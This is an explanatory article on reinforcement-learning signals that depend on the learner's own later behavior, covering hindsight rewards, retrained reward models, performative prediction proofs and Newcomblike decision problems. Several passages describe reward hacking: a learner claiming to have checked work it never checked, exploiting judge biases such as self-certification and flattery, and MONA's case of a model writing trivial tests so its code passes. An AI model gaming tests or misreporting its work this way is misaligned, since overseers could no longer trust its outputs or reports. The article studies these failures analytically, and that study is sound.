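# Training signals that depend on the learner's own later behavior, and when they settle on what was intended

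## How a training signal comes to depend on what the learner does later

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving scores for the results. The program is called the agent, or learner, and everything it acts on is the environment, which may be a chessboard, a robot's workspace or a web browser. At each step the learner observes something about the environment and picks an action, and the environment changes. The score is a number called the reward, which the learner receives along the way or only at the end. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a beginner's guide to the field, describes reward as a measure of how good or bad the current state of the world is.

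In much current training, an early action is often scored only after the learner has finished, rather than immediately as in the simplest case, and the score depends on what the learner did in between. When training changes the learner's later behavior, the right score for the early action changes too. Such training may therefore never settle, or may settle on behavior its designers didn't want.

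A policy, written π, is the learner's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to every possible action in each situation. For a language model, the policy is its probability distribution over next outputs. A trajectory is the record of every observation and action in one attempt. If the record is text, it is called a transcript. The return is the total reward collected over a trajectory, or from a given step onward.

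Learners also have to explore, which means trying actions whose worth they don't yet know. Reward may come only after many actions that earn nothing, so always taking the action with the best immediate reward may not lead to a high return, as *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. Most of the learners discussed here explore simply because their policies are partly random.

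### Four signals that arrive after the fact

A hindsight target is a training signal for an action that is computed after seeing later parts of the trajectory. The simplest kind is a score for a whole transcript. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to carry out tasks on live websites. After each attempt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged whether the model had completed the task, using the instruction, the final answer, recent screenshots and the history of actions and page responses. An attempt earned a positive reward only if GPT-4.1 judged it successful and it followed the required output format. Yang and colleagues then compared each attempt with others at the same task and applied the resulting number to the text the model had produced at every turn. A sensible first action in a failed attempt therefore gets the same number as the mistake that caused the failure.

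Relabeling keeps the record of what the learner did and replaces the goal. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, describes an agent that searches seven suppliers and finds one just above a price cap. The agent has failed the request, but its comparison is complete and correct and would have satisfied a slightly different request, such as one with a higher cap. In Ding's software, one language model writes such a request and a second, independently trained model checks that the transcript fulfills it. The new request and the transcript then enter the training data as a success. The idea predates language-model agents. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, built an algorithm on the observation that any trajectory is a successful demonstration of reaching wherever it ended up. In robotics, *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*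 (2026) relabels a robot policy's failed attempts, during training, with the tasks they did accomplish.

A third kind of signal comes from a reward model, a model trained on human or AI judgments to predict the score an output would receive. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies what happens when developers repeatedly retrain the reward model during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each round, the latest policy writes two answers to each of a set of instructions, and a labeler picks the better one. The paper's simulation used a much larger reward model in place of a human labeler. Developers then train a new reward model on those choices and train the policy against it. They retrain the reward model because a policy under optimization drifts toward outputs unlike any in the old model's training data, and the old model's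 scores become unreliable for those outputs.

Finally, a learner can act as its own teacher. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) asked a model for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model wrote one, and the feedback was "Don't include n." They then showed the same model the question and the feedback, and had it recompute the probability of each piece of its old answer. The probability fell where the answer was wrong and hardly changed elsewhere. Training moves the ordinary model, which has not seen the feedback, toward these revised probabilities. The model that sees the feedback is called the self-teacher. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the two as one model in two roles, under different prompts. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) extends the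 method to agents that act in several steps, with a teacher that reassesses each recorded action using its observed consequence.

### Two loops

Behind these signals lie two kinds of dependence on later behavior, and it is easy to run them together.

One way a training signal can depend on later behavior is within a single attempt, where the value of step 1 depends on how the learner will handle step 2. The standard definition of value includes this dependence. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the value of an action as the return to expect from taking it "under a given policy". If the policy changes, the value can change, even if the action and the situation stay the same.

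Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, make the dependence explicit for tasks that end in plain success or failure and in which each action has one definite result. Write Φ(s) for the chance that the current policy eventually succeeds from situation s. Then

Φ(s) = sum over actions a of π(a | s) × Φ(situation that a leads to).

The chance of success now is the average of the chances one step later, weighted by how often the policy leads to each next position. Any improvement in late play therefore raises the value of the earlier positions that lead to it. Zhu and colleagues also derive how much more common an action is among successful attempts from a position than among all attempts from it. If the action raises the chance of success from 20% to 40%, it is twice as common among the successful attempts. This ratio can serve as credit for the action in hindsight, and it also changes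 as the policy changes.

In the other loop, which runs across training rounds, the learner's outputs change the data or the judge that will score it next. Wolf and colleagues' reward model is a clear example, since each new version learns from the policy's latest answers. This loop exists only when developers rebuild part of the training signal from what the learner has produced, whereas the within-attempt loop exists in every multi-step task, even with a perfect reward that never changes.

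### Planning and checking

A toy case shows what the within-attempt loop can do by itself. A learner takes two steps. It first chooses between "plan" and "quick", and then between "check" and "skip". A judge with a fixed scoring rule reads the whole transcript and gives 2 for "plan" then "check", 0 for "plan" then "skip", and 1 for "quick" then "skip". (Quick work leaves nothing to check.)

Let p be the probability that the learner checks after it has planned. Planning is then worth 2p on average, and quick work is worth 1. If p starts at 0.3, planning is worth only 0.6, so a learner that shifts toward the better-scoring first step will plan less, and it may stop planning before it has learned to check. Once p passes 0.5, planning becomes the better-scoring first step, even though planning itself and the judge have not changed.

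Suppose the learner plans in half of its attempts and checks three out of ten of its plans. The average score is then 0.8, and a method that compares attempts with the average gives +0.2 to quick transcripts, −0.8 to plans without a check and +1.2 to plans with one. Every action in a transcript receives that transcript's value, so "check" gains each time it appears. "Plan" gains in three out of ten planned attempts and loses in the other seven, for an average of −0.2. The learner therefore gets better at checking its plans while learning to plan less often.

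Which of these wins depends on exploration, because real learners estimate values from the attempts they make. In a batch of 100 attempts with planning at one half, about 15 show a plan followed by a check. If planning has dropped to 2%, more than half of such batches contain no example of it, and the learner has almost no evidence that checking helps. An idealized learner with exact values for every situation, including those it no longer visits, would switch to checking after a plan in one round and return to planning in the next, which is the kind of progress the policy improvement theorem guarantees.

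### What stays fixed under a frozen judge

In this example, the target for the first step changes, but the objective of the training as a whole stays the same.

A frozen judge is one whose scoring rule does not change during training. It gives each transcript τ a score R(τ), and each policy produces transcripts with certain probabilities. Every policy therefore has one expected score,

J(π) = average of R(τ) over the transcripts that π produces.

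This number doesn't depend on when it is measured or on what the learner was like before, so two policies compared today would rank the same way after a thousand rounds. In the toy case, with q for the probability of planning, J = 1 + q(2p − 1). This function is fixed, and its maximum is 2, where the learner always plans and always checks. Its slope in the direction of more planning, 2p − 1, changes as the learner's p changes, from −0.4 when p is 0.3 to +0.4 when p is 0.7.

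*ARCA* (2026) writes the objective for language models in this form, as the expected score of a whole output, and spreads one number evenly over all the output's tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Subtracting an average score first, as in the batch above, doesn't change the expected direction of the update as long as that average does not depend on the action in question. The tasks and the environment must also stay fixed, which is only approximately true on live websites like those Yang and colleagues used.

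Training on a fixed objective may still not reach the objective's highest value. If q falls to zero while p is below one half, J equals 1 and no small change to either probability raises it, so training can settle there.

Dividing the score among the steps can also change the objective. In *ARCO* (2026), a model reads a complete trajectory and its final reward, then scores each step so that the step scores add up exactly to that reward. The learner still maximizes the expected score if training credits every action with the full sum, but not if it credits each action only with its own share. *ARCO* also adapts its scoring criteria alongside the agent, so its judge is not frozen, even though it reads the whole trajectory.

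The other hindsight targets lose the fixed objective in different ways. With relabeling, the examples come from the learner. Each round of Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm makes the recorded actions more probable, given the goals they reached, averaged over trajectories that earlier policies produced. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, describe the same procedure for a family of methods: fit a new policy to the old one's relabeled attempts, replace the old policy with it, and collect more attempts. Each replacement changes the average. The underlying aim, to raise the chance of reaching whatever goal the learner is given, stays fixed. Ghosh and colleagues prove a bound relating that chance to the average over past attempts, but it is the average that each round maximizes. Relabeling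 alone doesn't make the training signal depend on the learner's later behavior. In Ding's main experiments, a separate, weaker model collected the failures once, so the models being trained had no influence on their own data. They gain that influence when the trained model collects more data, which Ding also tried, over four rounds.

A retrained reward model replaces the previous scoring rule, so the same answer can score well in round two and badly in round three. This can happen even if people's preferences stay constant, because the policy trains on the current reward model's estimate of them.

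Hübotter and colleagues say that the self-teacher's signal is biased with respect to the expected reward. The signal also changes during training, because teacher and student share their weights and each update to one alters the other. When the teacher copied the student's latest weights, training eventually diverged. Holding the teacher at its starting weights removes that source of change, but it does not restore the expected score as the objective, because the student is still matching predictions that depend on feedback from its own newest attempts.

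### Stable, optimal and intended

Once a learner influences its own training signal, "the best policy" can mean several things. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the terms for distinguishing them in its study of predictions that affect what they predict. For example, a bank that estimates an applicant is likely to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

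A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that results from its own use. The bank's estimates then match the defaults that follow from the rates it charges, and retraining on those defaults returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it does best when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. To find it, the bank would have to predict how borrowers would behave under every possible model and compare the results. Checking stability only requires comparing models on the present data. Retraining reaches a stable model under certain conditions.

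A forecast can be stable under retraining and still have the largest error of any forecast available. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) gives a case that amounts to a coin that leans toward whatever the forecaster announces. A forecast of fifty-fifty produces a fair coin, which matches the forecast, so retraining doesn't change it. A forecast further from fifty-fifty would tilt the coin and make it easier to predict. If the coin leans strongly enough, the stable fifty-fifty forecast is the one with the largest error. The learner that has settled on quick work is in a similar position, because its data consist entirely of quick transcripts that score 1 and nothing in them would lead it to change.

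The intended optimum is the behavior the designers wanted, and it may be neither of these. The bank presumably wanted loans that people repay, which differs from accurate forecasts of default. In the planning example, suppose the judge cannot distinguish a real check from a claim to have made one. "Plan, then claim to have checked" then scores 2 as well. If claiming is easier to learn than checking, training may well arrive at this behavior, which is a maximum of a fixed objective.

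*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a language-model judge's score as the true reward plus bias and noise, and lists self-certification among the biases, along with wordiness and flattery. Noise tends to average out over many attempts, but the learner can find and exploit a bias. When *Weblica* (2026) compared its own judge of web-agent transcripts with human evaluators, the two agreed 88% of the time. That seems good enough to learn from, but optimization will favor any transcripts in the other 12% that the judge overrates.

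*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. In one of the paper's cases, which has two steps like planning and checking, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote the code that those tests would grade. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made the code trivial to write.

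## Proofs about retraining until nothing changes

Performative prediction isolates the feedback loop that runs across training rounds. The learner deploys a model, people react to its forecasts, and the learner trains the next model on what they did. Each case gets only one forecast, so no early action depends on a later one, and only the data change in response to the model. Agents that act over many steps need more theory, but this simple setting already allows proofs about when retraining stops changing the model and how good the final model is.

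### Two ways to be the best model

Perdomo and colleagues describe a model by its parameters, a list of numbers θ. The distribution map D assigns to each θ a distribution D(θ), the distribution of the data that appear while that model is in use. A data point z usually combines a person's features with an outcome, such as a loan applicant's income and whether they defaulted. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on z. The learner doesn't know D, which stays the same over time, and can observe D(θ) only by deploying θ.

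The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ).

The decoupled risk separates the model in use from the model under test:

DPR(θ, θ′) = average of ℓ(z; θ′) over data z from D(θ).

A model θ_S is performatively stable if θ′ = θ_S minimizes DPR(θ_S, θ′), and a model θ_O is performatively optimal if it minimizes PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ). If G(θ) is the model produced by retraining on the data from θ, then a stable model is one for which G(θ) = θ.

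### Why weak influence lets retraining settle

Whether retraining settles depends on three constants. The first is the sensitivity ε. If two models are one unit apart, their data distributions differ by at most ε. Perdomo and colleagues measure that difference by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant β is an upper limit on how much the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters changes when a data point moves by one unit. The constant γ is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss. A loss with γ above zero is strongly convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl at least as curved as a certain parabola, so it has a single lowest point.

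Perdomo and colleagues proved that if εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model and retraining converges to it from any start. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. At a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance at least a thousandfold, but at 0.99 it takes almost 700 rounds to guarantee the same reduction.

The proof follows a difference between two models once around the loop. Take models θ and θ′, and retrain on the data of each. The two data distributions differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, where the bars denote distance, so the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖ at any given point. At G(θ′), the slope on the data from θ′ is zero, because that is the bottom of its bowl. (This assumes that the bottom lies inside the allowed range of parameters; the general proof differs slightly.) On the data from θ, the slope at the same point is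 therefore at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖. But the slope of a bowl with curvature γ grows by at least γ per unit of distance from the bottom. So the bottom for the data from θ must be close by:

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) × ‖θ − θ′‖.

Retraining thus pulls any two models closer together, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining converges to a single model. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) construct a case in which retraining on the latest data converges no faster than this rate, so the rate is the best possible in general.

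Perdomo and colleagues also bound how far a stable model can lie from an optimal one. Let L be the most that a model's loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Then

‖θ_O − θ_S‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

To see why, let d be the distance between the two models. Because the loss is curved, θ_O does worse than θ_S on the data from θ_S by at least (γ/2)d². But θ_O is optimal, so it does at least as well on its own data as θ_S does on its own. Switching from the data of θ_S to the data of θ_O must therefore lower the loss of θ_O by at least (γ/2)d². The two distributions are at most εd apart, so the switch can lower the loss by at most Lεd. Hence (γ/2)d² ≤ Lεd, which gives d ≤ 2Lε/γ. When influence is weak and the loss is strongly curved, the two models are close, and it hardly matters which one a developer aims for.

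### A coin that leans toward the forecast

An example from Perdomo and colleagues makes it possible to calculate everything. A feature x is either +1 or −1, and an outcome y is 1 with probability

1/2 + μx + εθx.

The model forecasts 1/2 + θx, and its loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. In this example, the real connection between feature and outcome is μ = 0.2, and the effect of the forecast is ε = 0.25.

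Retraining on the data from θ recovers the true rate, so G(θ) = 0.2 + 0.25θ. Starting from 0, the learner gets 0.2, then 0.25, then 0.2625, and approaches 0.2/0.75, or about 0.267. Here β and γ are both 2, so by the theorem each round must shrink the distance to this limit at least fourfold, and it shrinks exactly fourfold. At the limit, the model forecasts 0.767 for x = +1, and y is 1 in 76.7% of those cases, so the forecast is calibrated to the outcomes that result from using it.

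The optimal model is different. If the true rate is r and the forecast misses it by e, the average squared loss is e² + r(1 − r). In ordinary forecasting r(1 − r) is noise about which nobody can do anything. Here the forecast moves r, and a rate further from one half has less noise. Writing out the risk gives

PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.5θ²,

which is lowest at θ = 0.4. That model forecasts 0.9 for x = +1, while the true rate is 0.8. The miss costs 0.01, but the noise falls from 0.179 to 0.16, so the total is 0.17 instead of 0.179. A bolder forecast wins because it makes the outcome more predictable. The two models are 0.133 apart. If θ may not exceed 0.5, so that every forecast is a probability, the general bound allows up to 0.25.

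Now let y = 1 mean that a borrower defaults and x = +1 mark the riskier group. Compared with the stable model, the optimal one causes one extra default for every thirty borrowers in that group and overstates their risk. A bank that wanted honest forecasts should prefer the stable model. A bank that mainly wanted to keep the riskier group out of default would do better with θ = 0, which forecasts fifty-fifty for everyone and gives a default rate of 70%. "Optimal" means lowest loss after counting the forecast's own effects, and a model can lower squared loss as much by making outcomes more predictable as by predicting them better. Treating the performative optimum as the intended behavior therefore assumes that the designers wanted those effects.

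The stable model isn't necessarily a good one either. When μ is zero, this is the coin from the previous section, whose stable fifty-fifty forecast can be the worst available, and the convergence theorem doesn't rule that out. Suppose ε is 0.8 and θ ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. The ratio εβ/γ is then 0.8, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.8 and brings the learner closer to fifty-fifty from any start. The risk is 0.25 − 0.6θ², which is 0.25 at fifty-fifty and 0.10 at either end of the range. The distance bound doesn't rule this out, because when ε is this large the bound exceeds the distance from the middle of the range to either end.

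### Where convergence fails

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing. The most surprising case is a loss with no curvature. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, with loss yθ and y = εθ. For fixed y, the loss is a straight line in θ. The only stable model is θ = 0. If θ starts even slightly above 0, y is positive and the best response is −1. That makes y negative, so the next model is +1. The learner then alternates between −1 and +1 forever, however small the positive value of ε.

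Too much influence has a similar effect when the loss is curved. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance between θ and z, and deploying model θ produces the data point z = −θ. Then εβ/γ is 1. A learner that starts at θ = 1 alternates between 1 and −1 as it retrains, and never gets closer to the stable model at 0.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that retrains a credit-scoring model on real applicant records. Applicants shifted the features they could change, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. The constant ε set how far they shifted. Retraining settled within a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε, as the theory would suggest, though the researchers themselves had specified how applicants would react.

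All of this still assumes that the data shift smoothly. In the threshold example, also from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1 and the loss is (z − θ)². The outcome z is 0 if θ is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Every model produces an outcome of 0 or 1, so the best response is always 0 or 1. But deploying 0 produces the outcome 1, and deploying 1 produces the outcome 0, so no model is stable, and retraining on the latest data alternates between 0 and 1 forever. There is still an optimal model, θ = 1/2, with a loss of 1/4.

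Thresholds of this kind are common where people act on predictions. A doctor treats patients whose predicted risk is above some level, and a school helps students whose predicted chance of graduating is below some cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, report that an earlier study of Wisconsin public schools found a jump in students' likelihood of graduating at the cutoff for an intervention. They take such jumps as evidence against the smoothness that earlier proofs needed.

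The Wisconsin case bears on the theory less directly than that suggests, because the jump is in an individual student's outcome. If predictions in a large district are spread evenly, a small change in the model moves only a few students across the cutoff, and the overall distribution of the data may still shift gradually. But the distribution can jump, as in the threshold example, if many students have almost the same prediction near the cutoff.

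### Stable models that exist but are hard to find

When the data do shift smoothly and the parameters have a bounded range, a stable model exists however strongly the model influences the data, though retraining may not find it. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a stable model is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ is somewhat above 1, so there is probably no other method that can always do it efficiently.

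PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may take impractically long to find. The standard picture is an enormous network of one-way roads, where every junction has at most one road in and one road out. Given the start of one route, the task is to find another endpoint, which must exist. Following the route works, but it may be exponentially long. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class, including finding a Nash equilibrium, a state of a game in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Anagnostides and colleagues consider such a method unlikely.

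Their argument hides a hard problem inside the world's reaction. With squared loss, retraining simply returns the average of the data, so a stable model is one whose data average out to the model itself. Now take any puzzle that asks for a point which some function T leaves unchanged, and let the data from θ average to

(1 − λ)θ + λT(θ).

The stable models are then exactly the solutions of the puzzle. If λ is small, the data mostly follow the model and εβ/γ is barely above 1, but the stable models still solve the puzzle. For an accuracy of 0.001, hard cases appear among problems with a ratio of at most about 1.07. Some use only squared loss and data that shift in proportion to the parameters. An efficient method still exists if the ratio exceeds 1 by far less than the required accuracy.

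Another of their results doesn't depend on assumptions about PPAD. If a method can only choose a model and observe what retraining on its data would return, the number of such queries it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the worst case. A developer might try to avoid this by penalizing large parameters, which raises γ and can push the ratio below 1. But Anagnostides and colleagues note that a penalty that heavy may eliminate the stable models worth having. These results describe worst cases, and the problem may be much easier for a particular bank or school.

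### Mixing models instead of choosing one

Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems, nonexistence and hardness, by letting the learner randomize. A mixture is a random choice among several models, made anew at each deployment. A school department could draw a model at random for each student, who would then react to that model's forecast. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the pooled data from all these draws.

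Such mixtures come out of ordinary learning methods. Suppose that in round t a learner deploys θ_t and then sees a data point z_t from D(θ_t). After T rounds, its regret is

Regret_T = sum of ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − lowest sum of ℓ(z_t; θ) that any fixed θ could have had.

A no-regret learner's regret per round goes to zero even if an opponent chooses each loss after seeing the model. Farina and Perdomo prove that if such a learner keeps all its models θ_1 to θ_T and picks among them with equal probability, the mixture is stable up to an error of Regret_T/T. They assume nothing about D, which can depend on the model in any way, including by jumping or reversing direction.

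The proof compares the mixture with any fixed rival θ\* on the mixture's own data. The mixture's excess loss is the average over rounds of the expected difference between the loss of θ_t and the loss of θ\* on data from D(θ_t). The proof replaces each expected difference with the difference on the actual data point z_t. Because the learner chose θ_t before z_t appeared, each replacement introduces an error that is zero on average given everything that came before, so the errors cancel in expectation. What remains is the learner's average regret against θ\*, which is at most Regret_T/T. The bound holds even though the model affects the data, because the regret guarantee already covers an opponent who reacts to every move.

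Two common methods qualify. Gradient descent takes a small step after each data point, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, though perhaps flat in places). Retraining on all the data so far has an error that shrinks roughly as (log T)/T if the loss is strongly convex. The same proof covers several learners that shape one another's data, such as competing navigation apps.

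### Why old data help

The threshold example shows the difference between retraining on only the latest data and retraining on all the data. Both learners below start at 0. The one with full memory deploys the average of all outcomes so far.

| Round | Model from latest data | Outcome | Model from all data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
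| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.571 | 0 |

In both cases, the world alternates between 1 and 0. The short-memory learner moves its model to each new outcome, so it is wrong by 1 every time. The full-memory learner treats each new outcome as one data point among many, so its corrections shrink and its model approaches 1/2. After 1,000 rounds, the best fixed model in hindsight is 1/2, with a total loss of 250. The short-memory learner has a total loss of 1,000 and therefore a regret of 750, while the full-memory learner has a regret of about 3.

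In this example, the mixture also approaches the lowest possible risk, 1/4, but only by luck. Farina and Perdomo cite work on cases where stable solutions have the highest risk.

The full-memory learner hasn't found a stable model either, since none exists. If it stopped learning and deployed 1/2 forever, the outcome would always be 1, and the next retraining on fresh data would return 1. The mixture works because some of its models are at 1/2 and others are just above it, on the other side of the switch, so the outcomes balance. Its error only approaches zero, and no mixture in this example is exactly stable. Anyone who knew which model was in use each time could predict the outcome perfectly, but the guarantee compares the mixture only with fixed models, which can't use that knowledge.

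Keeping all past data can be expensive, and a learner may get much of the benefit from keeping some. Khorsandi and colleagues study retraining on weighted combinations of past datasets. They use a different measure of influence, which compares models by their predictions rather than by their parameters and requires a loss that is convex in the prediction. This suits neural networks better, since squared error is convex in the prediction even when it is not convex in the network's weights, although the proof also needs the set of available prediction functions to be convex. On their scale, retraining on the latest data can fail once influence passes 1. Under an extra condition on how the data shift, averaging the two latest datasets guarantees convergence up to about 1.155. (This figure is not a limit on εβ/γ.)

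They tested the idea in a simulated credit market built on real applicant data, averaging results over 500 runs. They measured how much a model's loss changed once applicants had reacted to the model. Training on two datasets instead of one nearly halved that change, especially in early rounds, and including more past datasets reduced it further, but by less each time. Developers who retrain a reward model must also choose whether to use only the latest answers or all the answers so far.

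In the original setting of Perdomo and colleagues, Khorsandi and colleagues construct a problem in which no weighting of past datasets multiplies the distance by less than εβ/(2γ) per round. Using old data can therefore at best halve the guaranteed factor. They also prove, within their own framework, that reweighting old data leaves the set of stable models unchanged, so it may help a learner reach a stable model but cannot create one.

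### What mixtures cost and where they fail

A no-regret learner may have to deploy a great many models before its mixture is accurate, which is a serious problem for a company that can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number sharply for convex losses. After each deployment, their method uses the slope of the loss on the new data to rule out part of the remaining search region. Once the region is small enough, it computes weights for the models already tried, with no further deployments. The number of models grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of decimal places of accuracy. For high accuracy, no method can do much better in the worst case. A large language model has billions of parameters, so even this method would require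 far too many deployments.

The same paper shows when a stable mixture yields a single stable model. The search produces a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture, in which the loss, on average over the mixture's models, does not slope downward toward any fixed alternative. If the loss is strongly convex and εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters in such a mixture gives a stable model. This holds even when the ratio is exactly 1, where retraining on the latest data can go back and forth forever. In the threshold example, the average is not stable, because the data jump, so no finite ε describes them.

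The need for convexity is a more serious limit. Farina and Perdomo prove that without it, even an approximately stable mixture may not exist. Suppose a model is a number θ between 0 and 1, the outcome z always equals θ, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², so a model does better the further it is from the outcome. Every model in use has a loss of 1, the worst possible. For any mixture, either the fixed model 0 or the fixed model 1 would do better on the pooled data by at least 1/4, so no mixture is even approximately stable. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its weights, so the guarantee for mixtures doesn't carry over to language models as it stands.

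### When the whole history matters

So far the data have depended only on the current model. On a music service, though, what people want to hear today depends on years of recommendations. In such cases there may be no fixed data distribution for any model, and retraining may have nothing to converge to. Farina and Perdomo therefore use a weaker condition. They call a sequence of models stable if its average loss is at most that of the best fixed model on the same data, plus an error that vanishes over time. Their earlier proof, almost unchanged, shows that every no-regret learner produces a stable sequence, however the data depend on the history of models.

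The guarantee applies only to comparisons "on the same data", which here means the listening habits that the actual recommendations produced. It does not cover the habits that would have formed under a rival model. Suppose a service has narrowed everyone's taste to a few songs. It can now predict the next choice very well, and there may be no fixed model that predicts better on that record, even if listeners would have been happier had the service recommended differently from the start.

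## Proofs about agents whose rewards depend on their own policy

Unlike a forecaster, an agent acts many times in one attempt, and the value of an early action depends on what the agent will do later. Training can still settle on the best policy if this is the only such dependence, but difficulties arise when the rewards or the effects of actions also depend on the policy.

### Steady improvement under a frozen judge

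Suppose a frozen judge scores whole transcripts. The learner's state is its situation at a given moment, which for a language model is the text so far. Let Q(s, a) be the average score if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy π until the attempt ends. Policy iteration computes Q for every state and action, switches to a new policy π′ that takes the action with the highest Q in each state, and repeats.

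These values go out of date as soon as the learner switches, because they assume that the old policy finishes the attempt. According to the policy improvement theorem, this does no harm: π′ scores at least as well as π. The theorem follows from an identity called the performance difference lemma, which is also the starting point of Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*. For attempts of limited length it reads

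J(π′) − J(π) = sum over states s of (expected visits to s under π′) × (average of Q(s, a) under π′ − average of Q(s, a) under π).

To derive it, let π′ take the first k steps of an attempt and π the rest. Increasing k by one changes the expected score by the difference in Q at the step that switches to π′, and these changes add up to the difference in expected score between the two policies.

Since π′ takes the best action in every state, no term in the sum is negative. If no change of action would help in any state, no other policy can have a positive term, so the current policy is already the best. A finite problem has finitely many policies that pick one action per state, so policy iteration reaches the best one in finitely many rounds.

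The identity counts visits under the new policy, so the values must be accurate in states that the old policy rarely or never reaches. In the planning example, the idealized learner returned to planning only because it had exact values for plans it no longer made. A learner that estimates values from its own attempts can keep doing quick work indefinitely if its old estimate of planning's value is too low.

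### Rewards that follow the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it will be, so they treat the car the same on both kinds of day. Careful days bring fewer accidents, presumably enough to outweigh the slower trips. But once a company deploys many cars that are always careful, other drivers learn that they can cut these cars off. Trips then become much slower and some of the safety benefit disappears, effects that the randomized days couldn't measure.

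A Newcomblike decision process is a multi-step decision problem in which the rewards and the next state can depend on the agent's whole policy π, as well as the current state and action. Bell and colleagues study value-based learners in such problems. These learners estimate the value of each action in each state and come to choose the actions with the highest estimates.

A policy is ratifiable if every action it chooses is a best action given that the learner is following that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, if its estimates become accurate for the policy it converges to. If the learner approached a policy that sometimes took an inferior action, its estimates would eventually rank another action higher, and it would move away from that policy. Common methods that keep a table of values meet the accuracy condition if they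 never stop exploring and the environment changes continuously with the policy. In that case, a ratifiable policy always exists.

Ratifiability is closely related to performative stability. If the environment is held fixed as it is under π and no change of action helps in any state, then π is the best policy for that environment, by the performance difference lemma. Solving that environment again therefore returns π.

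Newcomb's problem, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows that the best policy need not be ratifiable. A person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the person to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. In Bell and colleagues' version, the opaque box holds 10 with a probability equal to the learner's probability of taking only that box, and the transparent box always holds 5.

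| Probability of taking one box | Average reward from one box | Average reward from both | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, whatever the policy. The only ratifiable policy is therefore to take both every time, which earns 5, although always taking one box would earn 10. The learner converges steadily to this policy, the worst available, even though its estimates are correct throughout.

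The same payoffs can arise when a judge cannot see whether the learner checked its work, and trusts it according to how often it checks in general. Suppose full trust is worth 10 and skipping the check saves effort worth 5. At any level of trust, skipping gives the learner a higher payoff, so it gradually stops checking, loses the judge's trust and ends up with 5.

If the judge can see in each transcript whether the learner checked, the problem disappears, because the reward then depends on the action rather than on the policy. The same is true in most versions of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor foresees the actual choice with some fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary decision process can represent these versions, and a learner in one would learn to take one box if the predictor was accurate enough. A retrained reward model can fit either case, because it scores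 each answer individually, but the score also depends on the answers that the policy produced for its training data.

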